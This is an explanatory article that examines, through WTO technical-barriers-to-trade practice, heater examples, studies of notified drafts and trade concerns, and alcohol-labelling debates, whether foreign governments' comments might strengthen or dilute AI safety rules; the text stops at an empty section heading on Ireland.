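# Can governments improve AI safety rules by commenting on each other's drafts?

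## How governments comment on each other's draft rules

More than 160 governments use the World Trade Organization (WTO) to agree on common rules for trade and argue about breaches of them. Since 1995, one of its treaties, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement), has covered product rules for goods. Under the agreement, a technical regulation is a mandatory government rule on a product's characteristics, related production methods, or labels and packaging. Governments remain free to write such rules, but before adopting one, they must often show the draft to all the other members, give them time to send written comments, and take those comments into account.

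The negotiators were concerned about trade. A safety rule can also keep imports out, sometimes on purpose, and it is easier to change as a draft than as a law. As a side effect, officials now routinely read other countries' draft safety rules and ask for changes. Some governments are writing safety rules for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems that companies build on them. Comments from abroad might improve those rules or give AI companies another way to weaken them, and thirty years of trade practice offer some evidence about which is more likely.

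Safety rules for advanced AI mostly call for developers to assess what serious harm a model could do, test it for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents to an authority, and secure the model against theft and tampering. As of December 2026, few jurisdictions have binding rules of this kind. The EU's AI Act has the fullest set. Its duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching them since August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act, also in force since January 2026, requires risk assessment and incident monitoring for models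 trained with very large amounts of computing power. China requires security assessments of many public-facing generative AI services, though these mostly concern the content the services produce. The TBT Agreement covers goods, and it is unsettled whether an AI model counts as a good and so falls under the agreement.

### Which drafts a government must notify

The steps are easier to follow with an ordinary product. Suppose the product safety agency in Norland, an imaginary country, drafts a rule on portable electric heaters to reduce house fires. A heater that falls over must switch itself off within 30 seconds, and the box must carry a warning about curtains and bedding. A laboratory in Norland must test each model before it goes on sale. The requirements for the switch and the warning are a technical regulation. The laboratory test is conformity assessment, the treaty's name for testing,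 inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a rule.

The agency first has to look for an international standard. Under Article 2.4, a government must base its rule on a relevant international standard unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate aim. The article lists climate, geography and technological problems as examples of good reasons to depart from a standard. If a standard for heaters allows 60 seconds, Norland can still choose 30, but it should be ready to show why 60 is too long, perhaps because most of its houses are wooden.

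Under Article 2.5, Norland must, if another member asks, explain the justification for a rule that may significantly affect that member's trade. If Norland adopts the international standard, for safety or another aim listed in the treaty, the law presumes that its rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Other governments can try to rebut this presumption, but it still gives Norland a reason to copy the standard even if the standard is poor.

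Article 2.9 then sets two conditions for notification, the formal notice by which a government tells the others of a draft and opens it to their comments. Both conditions must hold:

- No relevant international standard exists, or the draft departs from the technical content of the one that does.
- The rule may have a significant effect on other members' trade.

Norland's draft meets both conditions, since it halves the time in the standard and Norland imports most of its heaters. If the agency had copied the standard's 60 seconds, or if nobody abroad had sold heaters in Norland, it would have had no duty to notify under this article. Norland judges for itself whether the conditions are met. Nobody in Geneva screens national drafts beforehand, and a government that wrongly fails to notify will hear about it only if another member notices.

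Once the duty applies, Norland must publish a notice that it plans such a rule. It must also notify the other members through the WTO secretariat, naming the products and briefly giving the rule's aim and the reasons for it. It must do both while it can still amend the text. On request, it must share the draft and, when possible, identify where the draft departs from the international standard. Article 5.6 requires nearly the same steps for the laboratory test.

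### Comments and replies

The notification appears on ePing, a public website that sends alerts to anyone who registers. A manufacturer in Estmark, an imaginary country that exports heaters, sees it but may not be able to read the draft. The notice is in English, French and Spanish, but the draft is normally only in the notifying country's language. A developed country must supply a translation on request, or a summary if the document is long, but waiting for one can take up much of the comment period.

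The treaty requires only that governments allow a "reasonable" time for comments. Some sources give 60 days and others 90, and both figures come from recommendations by the committee that oversees the treaty. The WTO's *Commenting on a TBT Notification* (2024) explains that the committee recommends at least 60 days and encourages members to allow more, such as 90, where they can. The committee particularly encourages developed countries to allow more than 60 days, so that developing countries have a fair chance to respond.

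Each member must maintain an enquiry point, an office that answers other members' questions about its product rules. In most countries this office also sends and receives comments. The WTO secretariat's guide, written with help from enquiry points in seven countries, advises each government to send a single comment per notification. Officials may write the comment from what firms and others tell them, or any stakeholder with a direct interest may draft it for them. The heater manufacturer can therefore write the comment that Estmark's government sends to Norland as its own view.

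Norland's enquiry point should acknowledge the comment within about five working days, then forward it to the agency that wrote the draft, which is best placed to answer. Estmark can expect an answer by the time Norland releases the next version of the rule or adopts it. The committee recommends that governments normally wait six months between publishing a rule and putting it into effect, so that producers can adapt.

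### What a government may lawfully ignore

Under Article 2.9.4, Norland must allow time for written comments without discriminating between members, discuss the comments if asked, and take both the comments and the discussions into account. It does not have to agree with them. The WTO guide repeats this duty but accepts that regulators may be unable to adopt any of the changes that others suggest. Norland may also refuse to extend the deadline, and it can decide whether to consider a comment that arrives late without an agreed extension. It may not ignore comments that arrive on time, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had ignored them or had considered and rejected them.

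This is partly because much of the correspondence is private. In one example from the guide, Switzerland notified stricter energy-efficiency standards for various appliances. Two members commented, and Switzerland answered both in writing. Because the members had not put their comments on ePing, Switzerland did not publish its answers. It did publish an addendum that explained how it had considered the comments and summarised the amendments. Anyone studying the case can therefore see how the draft changed, but not the full argument that preceded the change. Much of the evidence on foreign comments has the same gap.

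When a problem is urgent, a government can adopt a rule first and receive comments afterwards. Suppose one type of heater sets fire to forty homes in two weeks. Under Article 2.10, Norland may skip whichever of the usual steps it finds necessary to skip and adopt its rule at once. The article covers urgent problems of safety, health, environmental protection or national security that "arise or threaten to arise", so a government can act before any fire occurs. It must notify the other members immediately after adopting the rule and describe the urgent problem. It must then accept their comments, discuss them on request and take them into account, although the text is harder to change after adoption. Article 5.7 makes the same exception for testing and certification.

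### The committee

If Norland does not answer, or Estmark finds the answer unsatisfactory, Estmark can raise a specific trade concern, which is an objection or question that one member puts to another in the Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade. All WTO members sit on this committee, and it decides by consensus (Prevost 2013, *Transparency obligations under the TBT*), so it cannot order Norland to change anything without Norland's agreement. But Norland's delegate has to defend the 30 seconds in front of the other members, and other exporting countries may join in the objection.

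By the mid-2020s, WTO members were sending more than 4,000 notifications a year under the TBT Agreement. The great majority of these drafts never come up in the TBT committee. At the committee's 100th meeting, on 10–13 November 2026, members discussed 79 trade concerns, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). Even if every concern were new (and many are not), three such meetings a year would cover only about one notification in seventeen.

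Members also reported progress on three older concerns at that meeting. For example, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada reported progress on their concerns about Indonesia's law on halal products. These reports come from the governments that complained, so they mean that the exporting side is happier, which may or may not be good for the people the rule is meant to protect. The same caution applies to the finding of Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020), a German foundation, that trading partners address most concerns and relatively few become formal disputes. The foundation also observed that officials often raise these concerns on behalf of their firms.

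### Formal disputes and the missing court of appeal

Estmark's last resort is to bring a case. The two governments must first hold consultations. If those fail, a panel, usually of three people, hears the arguments and writes a report. A central test, in Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, is whether the rule restricts trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, taking account of the risks of not achieving it. Under the 1995 design, either side could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, whose ruling would normally be final. If Norland lost and kept its rule, Estmark could ask for permission to retaliate, for instance by raising tariffs on Norland's exports.

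The WTO's Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom hear each case, but it now has none. According to *Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body*, a column by Japan's economy ministry, their terms began to expire in June 2017 and none was left by December 2020. Appointing new members requires consensus, which the United States blocks. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that a proposal to start choosing new members failed for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026, when Colombia presented it on behalf of 132 WTO members. The United States repeated its view that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations not in the WTO agreements, and referred to 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 that it had identified a month earlier.

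But a government that loses before a panel can appeal, and the panel's report does not become binding while the appeal is pending. Because there is nobody to hear the appeal, it stays pending for good. Indonesia has done this in a case about its restrictions on raw material exports. In February 2026, the EU complained that Indonesia had in effect blocked a binding outcome even though other ways to appeal were available (EU 2026). Norland could do the same if it lost a case about its heater rule.

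Some members have closed this escape among themselves by joining the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators replace the Appellate Body in disputes between participants. Sumana and Van den Bossche, in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (2025), consider this stop-gap increasingly important because they expect the Appellate Body to stay out of action for years. Members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final. Governments still bring cases, and launched 13 in 2025, up from 10 in 2024, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). But a government that really wants a rule has less to fear from a WTO ruling than it did before 2019 if the complainant is outside the interim arrangement. If it changes a draft, it is now more likely to do so because the comment persuaded it,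 because it wants to stay on good terms, or because the other side can threaten it outside the WTO.

### Strengthened, diluted or clarified

Suppose Norland changes its draft after Estmark comments on it. The change alone does not show whether the comment helped, because the new text could give more protection than the draft would have, less, or the same amount.

**Strengthening** a draft means changing it to give more protection against the risk it addresses. For example, Estmark's fire service might send test results showing that carpets begin to smoulder after 15 seconds, and Norland might then cut its limit from 30 seconds to 10.

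**Dilution** is a change that lowers that protection, including by delay or exemption. Norland would dilute the draft if it put the start date back by two years, or if it exempted small heaters because Estmark's manufacturers find the switch too expensive to fit.

**Clarification** makes a rule clearer or easier to apply without changing the level of protection. The draft might not define when a heater counts as having fallen over. Norland then defines it as a tilt of more than 45 degrees, which its inspectors had already assumed.

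Some changes are hard to classify as clarifications or dilutions. Estmark will probably ask Norland to accept test reports from laboratories in Estmark. If those laboratories are as strict as Norland's, the change is a clarification, because heaters get cheaper and no less safe. If they are lax, it is a dilution, and readers can't tell which from the wording of the rule. A dilution isn't always a mistake, because a draft can require too much, and the exempted heaters may never have caused a fire. The yardstick measures only protection, not whether the savings were worth the loss of it. A draft that doesn't change may also be a success, if the comments against it were bad.

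Capture occurs when a regulated industry uses the comment process to get rules that serve it at the public's expense. An industry comment is not capture by itself. The heater manufacturer knows more about switches than anyone in Norland's government, and may be right that the draft's design would jam. A rule can also be diluted without capture, when a regulator accepts a bad argument offered in good faith.

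Still, the process leans towards exporters' concerns. The WTO guide offers officials eleven questions to help them decide whether to comment on a draft. These cover the effect on trade interests, less restrictive alternatives, discrimination, the time allowed for compliance and the use of international standards, but not whether the draft protects people enough. Another question, whether the draft has considered all available scientific and technical information, could lead to comments in favour of either stricter or looser rules. The guide does say that comments can supply missing scientific information, reveal unintended consequences and help a rule achieve its aim, and it counts consumer groups among the stakeholders whom officials should hear.

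## How often drafts change after foreign comments

Governments usually don't change a draft after notifying it to the WTO, or at least don't report a change. In *Backtracking Under Scrutiny* (2026), Lam, a doctoral student in political science at the University of California, Los Angeles, tracked 50,599 notifications from January 2010 to August 2024 and found that governments later modified or withdrew 3,434 of the drafts, or 6.8 percent. Lam also recorded which drafts had drawn foreign comments, so the paper comes close to a direct test of whether comments change rules, though its numbers need careful interpretation.

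Governments make these notifications in much the same way under two related treaties, the TBT Agreement and the SPS Agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health. A rule on heaters falls under the TBT Agreement, and a limit on pesticide residues in fruit falls under the SPS Agreement.

Lam wanted to explain why governments back down when the WTO can rarely force them to. Other governments cannot see a regulator's motives, Lam argues, so they judge a draft by the evidence that comes with it, and a moderate amount should attract the least opposition. A draft with no evidence looks like protectionism, while one with hundreds of pages also arouses suspicion and gives critics more to dispute. For example, when the EU supported one draft with extensive assessments by its food safety authority, the United States objected that they covered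 only a "small number of pollinator species".

Lam measured evidence by counting the pages each government uploaded with its notification. Governments modified 7.1 percent of the drafts with nothing attached, 5.5 percent of those with one to ten pages, and 7.4 percent of those with more than ten. The lower rate in the middle group fits the theory, but the difference is less than two percentage points and has more ordinary possible explanations. The uploaded pages may be the draft itself, and a longer draft has more to correct. A government that uploaded nothing may send the missing text later, and Lam's coding would count that as a modification.

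### What counts as a change

When a government has news about a draft it has notified, it files an addendum, or a corrigendum to correct something, under the original notification's number. Lam read these follow-ups and counted a draft as unmodified if it had none, or if its only one announced that the government had adopted the rule. Lam counted all other drafts as modified. Lam acknowledges that governments also file addenda to supply extra information or change the comment period, but the coding rule makes no exception for these.

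Take Norland, the imaginary country whose draft would make a heater that falls over switch itself off within 30 seconds. Lam's rule would code its next step as follows:

| What Norland does next | Lam's coding | Protection against fires |
|---|---|---|
| Gives other governments another 30 days to comment | Modified | Same |
| Cuts the limit to 10 seconds and announces the change | Modified | Higher |
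| Exempts small heaters and announces the exemption | Modified | Lower |
| Raises the limit to 60 seconds, but announces only that it has adopted the rule | Not modified | Lower |

The figure of 3,434 could therefore be too high or too low as a count of real changes. The extensions are the more serious problem for judging whether comments work. If Estmark, the imaginary exporter, asks for another 30 days and Norland agrees, the comment has produced a "modification" even though the text of the rule is unchanged. Comments and modifications would thus show some link even if regulators ignored everything that foreign governments wrote about substance. Lam does not break the 3,434 down by type, so the size of this effect is unknown.

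From regressions, Lam estimates that an economy ten times as large as another has about 40 percent higher odds of modifying a draft. Large economies may listen more or revise more, but the difference may also reflect paperwork, since they may just have more staff to file follow-ups.

Lam did not code the direction of the change either. He treated a modification as a retreat from a trade barrier, and so as good for consumers. To identify the drafts most likely to be protectionist, Lam divided a country's imports of the product by its imports and exports combined. A figure near one half means that domestic and foreign firms are competing for the same customers, which gives the government the strongest reason to favour its own firms. Modifications were more common in these markets, with a predicted rate roughly six percentage points higher than in markets with almost no imports.

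However, this measures the market rather than the rule. Norland imports most of its heaters, so its figure is high and its draft seems fairly unlikely to be protectionist. If Norland also had a heater industry that exported as much as the country imports, the same switch and warning label would count as protectionist. If a government weakened a good safety rule in such a market, Lam's results would include the change as a success for peer pressure.

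### Drafts with and without comments

The EU is the only WTO member that systematically publishes both the comments it sends and the comments it receives. Lam found on the EU's website for TBT comments that since 2010 the EU had commented on 1,431 foreign drafts and other governments had commented on 326 EU drafts. Lam then compared each country's drafts that had a recorded comment with its drafts that had none, so that a government that revises everything, or nothing, would not distort the result. The odds of modification were 1.86 times as high for drafts with a comment. For Canada, Lam's model predicts that 6.1 percent of drafts are modified when nobody comments and 10.8 percent when somebody does.

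Lam's estimate of how often Canadian drafts change after a comment is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6.4 to 17.7 percent, so comments could make almost no difference or nearly triple the rate.

The comments also probably didn't cause the whole gap. Suppose Norland's draft does not define when a heater counts as having fallen over. Norland's own manufacturers and testing laboratory complain, and Estmark's government comments too. Norland adds a definition. It would have done so without Estmark's comment, but in Lam's data the draft counts as one that changed after a comment. Foreign governments are more likely to comment on drafts that are important, controversial or badly written, and those drafts are more likely to change anyway. Comparing drafts within one country doesn't remove this problem, and Lam's estimate for comments doesn't also control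 for the product, the year or the length of the draft. Officials with little time may also save their comments for drafts they expect to change.

Lam's estimate could instead be too low. Governments might comment most on the rules they most dislike, including some that the regulator is determined to keep, so drafts that received comments would be unusually hard to change. I think the estimate is more likely to be too high, but the data aren't enough to confirm this.

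Lam does not report checking whether the comments came before the changes. An addendum with a revised text can open a new round of comments, and a draft that drew its first comment in that round would still count as a commented draft that changed, even though the change came first.

The result also becomes unsteady when Lam divides the drafts into smaller groups. One regression, on 17,344 drafts, allows the effect of a comment to vary with the number of pages and with protectionist pressure, meaning an import figure between 0.33 and 0.66. Adding up Lam's coefficients gives the odds of modification for a draft with a comment, relative to a similar draft without one:

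| Pages attached | Without protectionist pressure | With protectionist pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 times | 0.8 times |
| 1–10 | 1.1 times | Almost zero |
| More than 10 | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |

Lam emphasises the bottom right-hand figure, which fits the theory that a thick file becomes a liability once somebody starts to read it. But comments are associated with clearly more modifications in only two of the six groups. The "almost zero" probably means that the group contains few or no commented drafts that changed, and is not a real finding about drafts of that length. If comments generally led regulators to change their drafts, the figures should be more consistent across the groups.

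If the United States commented on a Chinese draft and the EU did not, Lam's data count the draft as uncommented. An unknown number of the drafts counted this way did receive comments, and if those comments had any effect, the true gap between commented and uncommented drafts is wider than the measured one. The data probably also omit comments under the SPS Agreement, since the EU website covers the TBT Agreement.

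Lam's figures for comments don't quite match. Lam reports that 5.5 percent of notifications had a recorded comment, but 1,431 and 326 add up to 1,757, which is only 3.5 percent of 50,599. The percentage may refer to a smaller group, such as TBT notifications alone, since 1,757 is 5.5 percent of about 32,000. Lam does not explain the difference.

### How many changes comments could explain

If comments cause the whole 4.7-point gap for Canada, and the gap is the same in every country, then a rough estimate is that comments led to about 83 extra modifications (4.7 percent of the 1,757 commented drafts). That is 2.4 percent of the 3,434.

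Under the same assumptions, governments modified about 190 of the commented drafts (10.8 percent of 1,757) and would have modified about 107 of them without any comment. More than half of the changes that followed a comment would therefore have happened anyway, so counting them all as effects of comments would overstate the effect more than twofold.

Other assumptions change the estimate, but not enough to make comments the main cause. If 5.5 percent of all 50,599 drafts received comments, comments would explain about 131 extra modifications, or 3.8 percent of the total. With the original 1,757 drafts, the confidence interval gives a range of 5 to about 200. If ten times as many drafts received comments as were recorded, comments would explain about 830 modifications, or a quarter. Even if every draft in the data had received a comment, a 4.7-point effect would leave more than 1,000 modifications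 unexplained.

The rest presumably come from drafting errors, objections at home, changes of government and extended deadlines. Lam's formal model has no place for these, because in the model a government can modify a draft only after a comment. It does so when

δ × ρ × S ≥ v

Here v is the value to the government of keeping its rule, δ is the chance that the objecting country escalates, ρ is the chance that the government then suffers a legal or reputational loss, and S is the size of that loss. Suppose the heater rule is worth 10 million euros to Norland, the chance of escalation is 20 percent, and the chance of a loss after escalation is 50 percent. Norland keeps the rule if a loss would cost 60 million, because the expected cost is 6 million, but gives way if a loss would cost 120 million, which raises the expected cost to 12 million.

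The model may fairly describe how some governments decide, but its regulators never learn anything about safety from comments. They give up a good rule as readily as a bad one if both have the same political value to them. The Estmark fire service's knowledge of how fast carpets smoulder therefore has no effect in the model.

Actual exchanges have had more mixed results. In an earlier version of *Backtracking Under Scrutiny*, Lam (2025) describes several exchanges from Chris Downes's research on how the EU answers comments. When Ecuador objected to proposed limits on pesticide residues in pineapples, the EU allowed a temporary tolerance and asked for more data. This temporarily weakened the proposal, although it may have harmed nobody. When Japan objected to the removal of some substances from a register of flavourings, the EU asked for new safety evidence before it would reconsider, so Japan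 had to show that the substances were safe. In a third case, the EU's executive was willing to reword a poultry certificate to suit American exporters, but opposition within the EU stopped it. Many comments get much less attention than these did. Lam cites work by Marianna Karttunen reporting governments' complaints that others often ignore their comments.

A count of modified drafts also misses the rules that officials soften before they notify them. Wolfe (2020), in *Reforming WTO Conflict Management*, suggests that the prospect of embarrassing questions may do as much as the threat of a formal dispute to make officials follow WTO rules. If Norland expects objections to 30 seconds, it may notify 60 from the start, or drop the rule. Delaying, weakening or abandoning a rule for fear of a trade or investment challenge is usually called regulatory chill. It would not appear in Lam's data, and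 it could easily affect more than 83 drafts in fifteen years. Expecting foreign comments can also help, for example if officials check their evidence more carefully because foreigners will read it.

An average over 50,599 notifications is a poor forecast for a rule on advanced AI, because most of the notified drafts drew no recorded comment. A safety rule that affected a few very large companies, most of them foreign, would draw a lot of attention, and the companies would have the money and motive to keep pressing for changes.

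### Concerns that reach the committee

Governments raise only some of their objections in the committee, as specific trade concerns. Karttunen counted 818 EU comments on other members' drafts between 2005 and 2014 and 161 EU concerns, roughly one for every five comments. Concerns tend to be the objections that a government cares about most or could not settle by letter. The committee's minutes record who said what, so researchers know far more about concerns than about comments.

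In December 2018, the EU notified other governments of a plan to stop approving chlorothalonil, a fungicide, and six governments commented in February. At the committee's meeting in March, three delegations submitted written questions and seven asked questions aloud, including four developing countries that had not commented earlier. The plan came up again at two more meetings. Wolfe, who traces the case, had no indication by early 2020 of whether the EU's answers had satisfied anyone.

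In a paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, Robert Wolfe of Queen's University in Canada compares the system to fire alarms rather than police patrols. Governments mostly respond to complaints from firms and seldom search other countries' rules for problems. A large majority of the Geneva delegates Karttunen interviewed said their concerns came mostly from the private sector. Firms have good reason to complain when a foreign rule costs them money, but hardly anyone has a similar reason to complain when a foreign rule gives people in that country too little protection.

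The process also has few users. The EU and the United States raised 518 concerns between 1995 and 2019, almost as many as the next eight members combined.

In *The Role of WTO Committees through the Lens of Specific Trade Concerns*, WTO staff members Cassehgari Posada, Ganne and Piermartini (2020) sorted 555 concerns from 1995 to 2018 by whether governments requested information, challenged a rule's compliance with the TBT Agreement, or did both. In about 16 percent of the concerns, governments only requested information, such as a translation or an explanation of a definition. In roughly a quarter they only challenged compliance, and in the remaining 60 percent or so they did both. In 63 percent of the challenges, governments argued that a rule restricted trade unnecessarily or had too weak a rationale.

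About a third of the concerns were about rules that the government had never notified, so the committee does reveal some hidden rules. The United States, for example, complained that Malaysia had not notified a requirement for hologram stickers on medicines. American officials and companies had already raised the matter with Malaysia, which had twice postponed the requirement. The stickers were presumably meant to help people spot counterfeits. If so, the postponements diluted the rule, whether or not the complaint about notification was justified.

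Cassehgari Posada and colleagues also found that 2 percent of concerns about drafts led to formal disputes (7 of 289), compared with 5 percent of concerns about adopted rules (13 of 266). They attribute the difference to drafts being easier for regulators to change. This is plausible, but there were very few disputes. Even if drafts and adopted rules were equally likely to end in a dispute, a gap this large would occur by chance more than one time in ten. Some drafts are also dropped for domestic reasons, which leaves no rule to dispute.

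Legal scholars who coded the minutes on more than 400 concerns found that a concern was about 20 percentage points less likely to end in a resolution when a government mainly accused another of breaking the rules than when it mainly asked for clarification. The likelihood was about two points lower for each additional time the issue came up, although that result was statistically weaker. The number of governments involved made no clear difference. The scholars concluded that cooperative exchanges work better than confrontational ones.

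They may be right, but much of this could result from how they defined a resolution. They generally counted a concern as resolved if the regulating government supplied the information or just promised to continue the discussion privately, and as unresolved if it defended its rule and changed nothing. Under this definition, a request for information is easier to resolve than an accusation, because an answer is enough, while an accused government will usually defend itself. Governments also have more reason to make and repeat accusations when the disagreement is serious, so the wording of the objection may have had little effect on the outcome.

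### Why "resolved" does not mean "improved"

The most encouraging figure comes from the WTO staff study, in which Cassehgari Posada, Ganne and Piermartini classed 475 of 535 concerns that did not lead to a dispute (89 percent) as resolved, most of them within a year. Governments do not report to the TBT committee how concerns end, so the study treated a concern as resolved if nobody had raised it for 24 months. The researchers acknowledge the weakness of this measure. A government may have stopped raising a concern because it got what it wanted, decided to live with the rule, or took the matter elsewhere. They proposed that governments report the outcomes, and repeated the proposal in the 2022 *World Trade Review* version of the study.

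Wolfe, who interviewed officials in Geneva in confidence, suggests other reasons why governments stay silent. Domestic lobbies may have lost interest, or the two governments may have traded the issue for a concession on something else. A large country that has found a way around a rule may not want to tell the others how. Governments are particularly reluctant to report a settlement that favours one country over the rest.

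India's rule on tyres shows how the silence method could mislead. In 2006 the EU objected to a new Indian certification system meant to make tyres safe on hot roads, and the United States, Japan and others later joined in. One complaint was that certification would cost foreign producers nearly 35 cents a tyre and local ones half a cent. India still adopted the rule in 2010. According to Beguin (2022), in *Specific Trade Concerns and Technical Barriers to Trade*, governments had raised the matter 37 times and were still hoping for a change. If they had stopped raising it, the method would have counted the concern as resolved two years later, even with the same tests and fees in force.

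The figure is much lower when it comes from the complainants. The Council for Trade in Goods, which oversees the TBT committee and the WTO's other committees on goods, heard 241 trade concerns between 1995 and May 2026. By 30 October 2026, the members that raised them had reported 46 as fully resolved and 39 as partly resolved, together 35 percent of the total, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). They reported the other 156 as unresolved or gave no information.

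Many concerns reach the Council because a member was dissatisfied with the outcome in a lower committee, so the Council gets a disproportionate share of difficult cases. Some of the 156 may also be resolved concerns that nobody reported. For both reasons, we can't conclude that the true rate for the TBT committee is 35 percent instead of 89. But the gap between the two figures is a reason not to assume that members who stay silent are satisfied.

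Better reporting would still not show whether foreign comments make rules safer. Under the Council's new method, only the members that raised a concern can say whether it is resolved. Suppose Estmark objects to Norland's 30-second limit. If Norland scraps the limit, Estmark reports the concern as resolved, even though more houses burn. If Norland explains how its laboratory runs the test and Estmark is content, the concern is also resolved, but safety is unchanged. If Norland reviews the evidence and tightens the limit to 10 seconds, Estmark's manufacturers are angrier and the concern stays open.

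Governments can resolve a concern without weakening protection. After years of complaints about its main law on chemicals, the EU made the law easier to comply with by offering technical advice to developing countries and help to small firms. Some of the concerns that governments failed to resolve were about rules worth keeping. Holzer (2018), in *Addressing Tensions and Avoiding Disputes*, gives the example of European restrictions on asbestos, where public fear of the health risks made the EU unwilling to give way. That case counts as a failure by the committee's measure, and it ended in a formal dispute.

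Researchers have to compare the objections with successive drafts of a rule to learn how the drafts change in response, as they have done for health rules on alcohol, food and tobacco.

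## Alcohol warning labels: industry arguments in government statements

The drinks industry has opposed warning labels in many countries, and researchers have catalogued the arguments it uses. The minutes of the TBT committee in Geneva record what governments say about the same labels. *Under the influence* (Barlow, Gleeson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two to find out how often government delegates make the same arguments as drinks companies.

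A search of the committee's minutes from 1995 to 2019 found ten proposals for health warnings on alcohol, the earliest of which reached the committee in 2010. They came from Ireland, India, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Thailand, Turkey and the Dominican Republic. The Dominican Republic wanted a single sentence saying that alcohol damages health, while Thailand wanted six rotating colour pictures, with captions about cirrhosis, accidents and sexual performance, covering at least 30 percent of every bottle.

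Governments made 212 statements about these proposals. In seven of those statements (3.3 percent), a delegate openly passed on a comment from industry. For example, an American delegate reported that US companies expected Thailand's labels to disrupt production.

They then drew up a list of 17 arguments that the alcohol industry regularly uses in domestic debates, based mainly on an earlier review of its role in policymaking. Two researchers coded a sample of the documents and settled their differences, and one of them coded the whole set. A statement counted as a match if it contained any argument on the list, whether or not the delegate mentioned industry. By this test, 117 of the 212 statements (55 percent) carried industry arguments. LSE's *Industry arguments against alcohol labelling influencing WTO policy discussions* (2022), a summary from the lead author's university, gives the published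 counts by type:

| Argument | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The label is too burdensome for producers | 57 (27%) | Australia told Ireland that its exporters would have to pay for special labels |
| The harm is smaller or narrower than the label implies | 46 (22%) | The EU told Turkey that only excessive drinking was a risk |
| The evidence is weak or missing | 42 (20%) | Mexico questioned South Korea's warning that alcohol causes cancer |
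| Another policy would work better | 15 (7%) | The EU suggested education and information to Kenya |

The counts add up to more than 117 because some statements contain several arguments.

### What a shared argument can show

Delegates and drinks companies clearly say many of the same things, but the study can't show that the delegates got their arguments from the companies. Monteiro and Sanchez (2022) welcomed the findings in a commentary, *How can we get sober from the influence of the alcohol industry?*, but noted that it was still unclear how governments had come to hold these positions. Barlow (2022), in a blog post also called *Under the influence*, accepts that some delegates may be repeating what they have read in newspapers or heard in other consultations. Barlow also told the university's press office that the committee was a key forum for alcohol industry influence on a global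 scale, which is more than the counts can support.

Some of the overlap comes from the treaty itself. To apply the test in Article 2.2, delegates must ask how much a rule contributes to its aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative would work as well. Suppose Estmark objects to Norland's heater rule. Its delegate will probably complain about the cost, ask for the evidence, and suggest a publicity campaign about keeping heaters away from curtains. All three arguments resemble ones on the researchers' list, and the delegate could think of them without having spoken to any company.

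According to the study's manuscript, the most common industry argument in government statements was that a rule was unnecessary, which appeared in 39 statements. New Zealand, for example, complained in 2010 that Thailand's labels were "unnecessarily trade restrictive", which is close to the wording of the treaty. The study also counted a statement in which the United States asked India what evidence it had considered, although the treaty entitles governments to ask for a justification. Barlow and colleagues did not code statements about other products for comparison. If delegates also complain about cost and evidence in half of their statements on tyres and toys, the 55 percent is weak evidence about the alcohol industry in particular.

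The 46 statements that played down the harm are harder to explain in this way. In 2010, Chile's delegate suggested a label telling drinkers that regular, moderate wine consumption could be good for them. Nothing in the TBT Agreement would lead a delegate to suggest this. The wine industry is an obvious source for the idea, though many doctors also believed it at the time.

The count of seven open attributions may be too low. In 2018, Australia's delegate told Ireland that Australian exporters were worried about the cost of special labels. That sounds like an open attribution, but the researchers name only the United States, Canada, South Korea and Mexico as making one. They seem to have counted only explicit reports of industry's statements, so delegates may be somewhat more candid than the 3.3 percent figure implies.

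### Speaking for exporters

Governments can reply that speaking for their exporters is part of their job. A winemaker in Chile has no vote in Ireland and can't address the committee, so only the Chilean government can raise the winemaker's concerns there. Delegates also have no duty to say where a comment came from. Barlow and colleagues acknowledge that governments may object because they believe in free trade or want to promote their own economies, and that these aims often coincide with what the alcohol industry wants.

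A company's argument may also be right. In 2016, the EU objected to a South African plan to rotate seven warnings over each twelve-month cycle. The EU pointed out that some drinks are sold many years after the producer labels them, so producers could not predict which warning to print. The researchers coded this as an industry argument, but it describes a real problem. Linking the rotation to the date of bottling would have clarified the rule without reducing the number of warnings drinkers saw.

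Other shared arguments are wrong. Mexico told South Korea that there was no scientific evidence that alcohol causes cancer, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies alcohol as a proven cause of cancer in humans (group 1). The minutes show that the Mexican delegate attributed this claim to Mexican industry, so the other delegates could see, as they usually can't, that it came from companies with a stake in the answer.

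The researchers' list of who commented on what suggests that governments judge labels partly by whose exports they affect. The EU commented on all nine of the proposals from outside the EU. Mexico and the United States each commented on eight, although Mexico was planning its own warnings and the United States has required one on alcohol since the late 1980s. In 2014, the EU told Turkey that excessive consumption, not all consumption, was risky. Nine years later it defended Irish labels that don't make that distinction. The scientific case against moderate drinking had become stronger by then, but the EU was also defending one of its own members.

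### Did the drafts change?

Barlow and colleagues could not trace what happened to the ten proposals after the committee discussed them, so they could not determine whether the objections had prevented, delayed or weakened any labels. The outcome is partly known for Thailand, whose proposal came up at seven meetings between 2010 and 2012 and drew comments from nine members. In a note, the researchers say they left Thailand's revised 2014 rule out of the study because it no longer required health warnings on packages.

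This large dilution followed years of objections from abroad, but it may have had other causes, such as opposition from Thailand's own brewers and distillers or a change in its government's priorities. To tell such causes apart, researchers need to know what happened at each stage, and much of this is public for Ireland.

### Ireland keeps its labels

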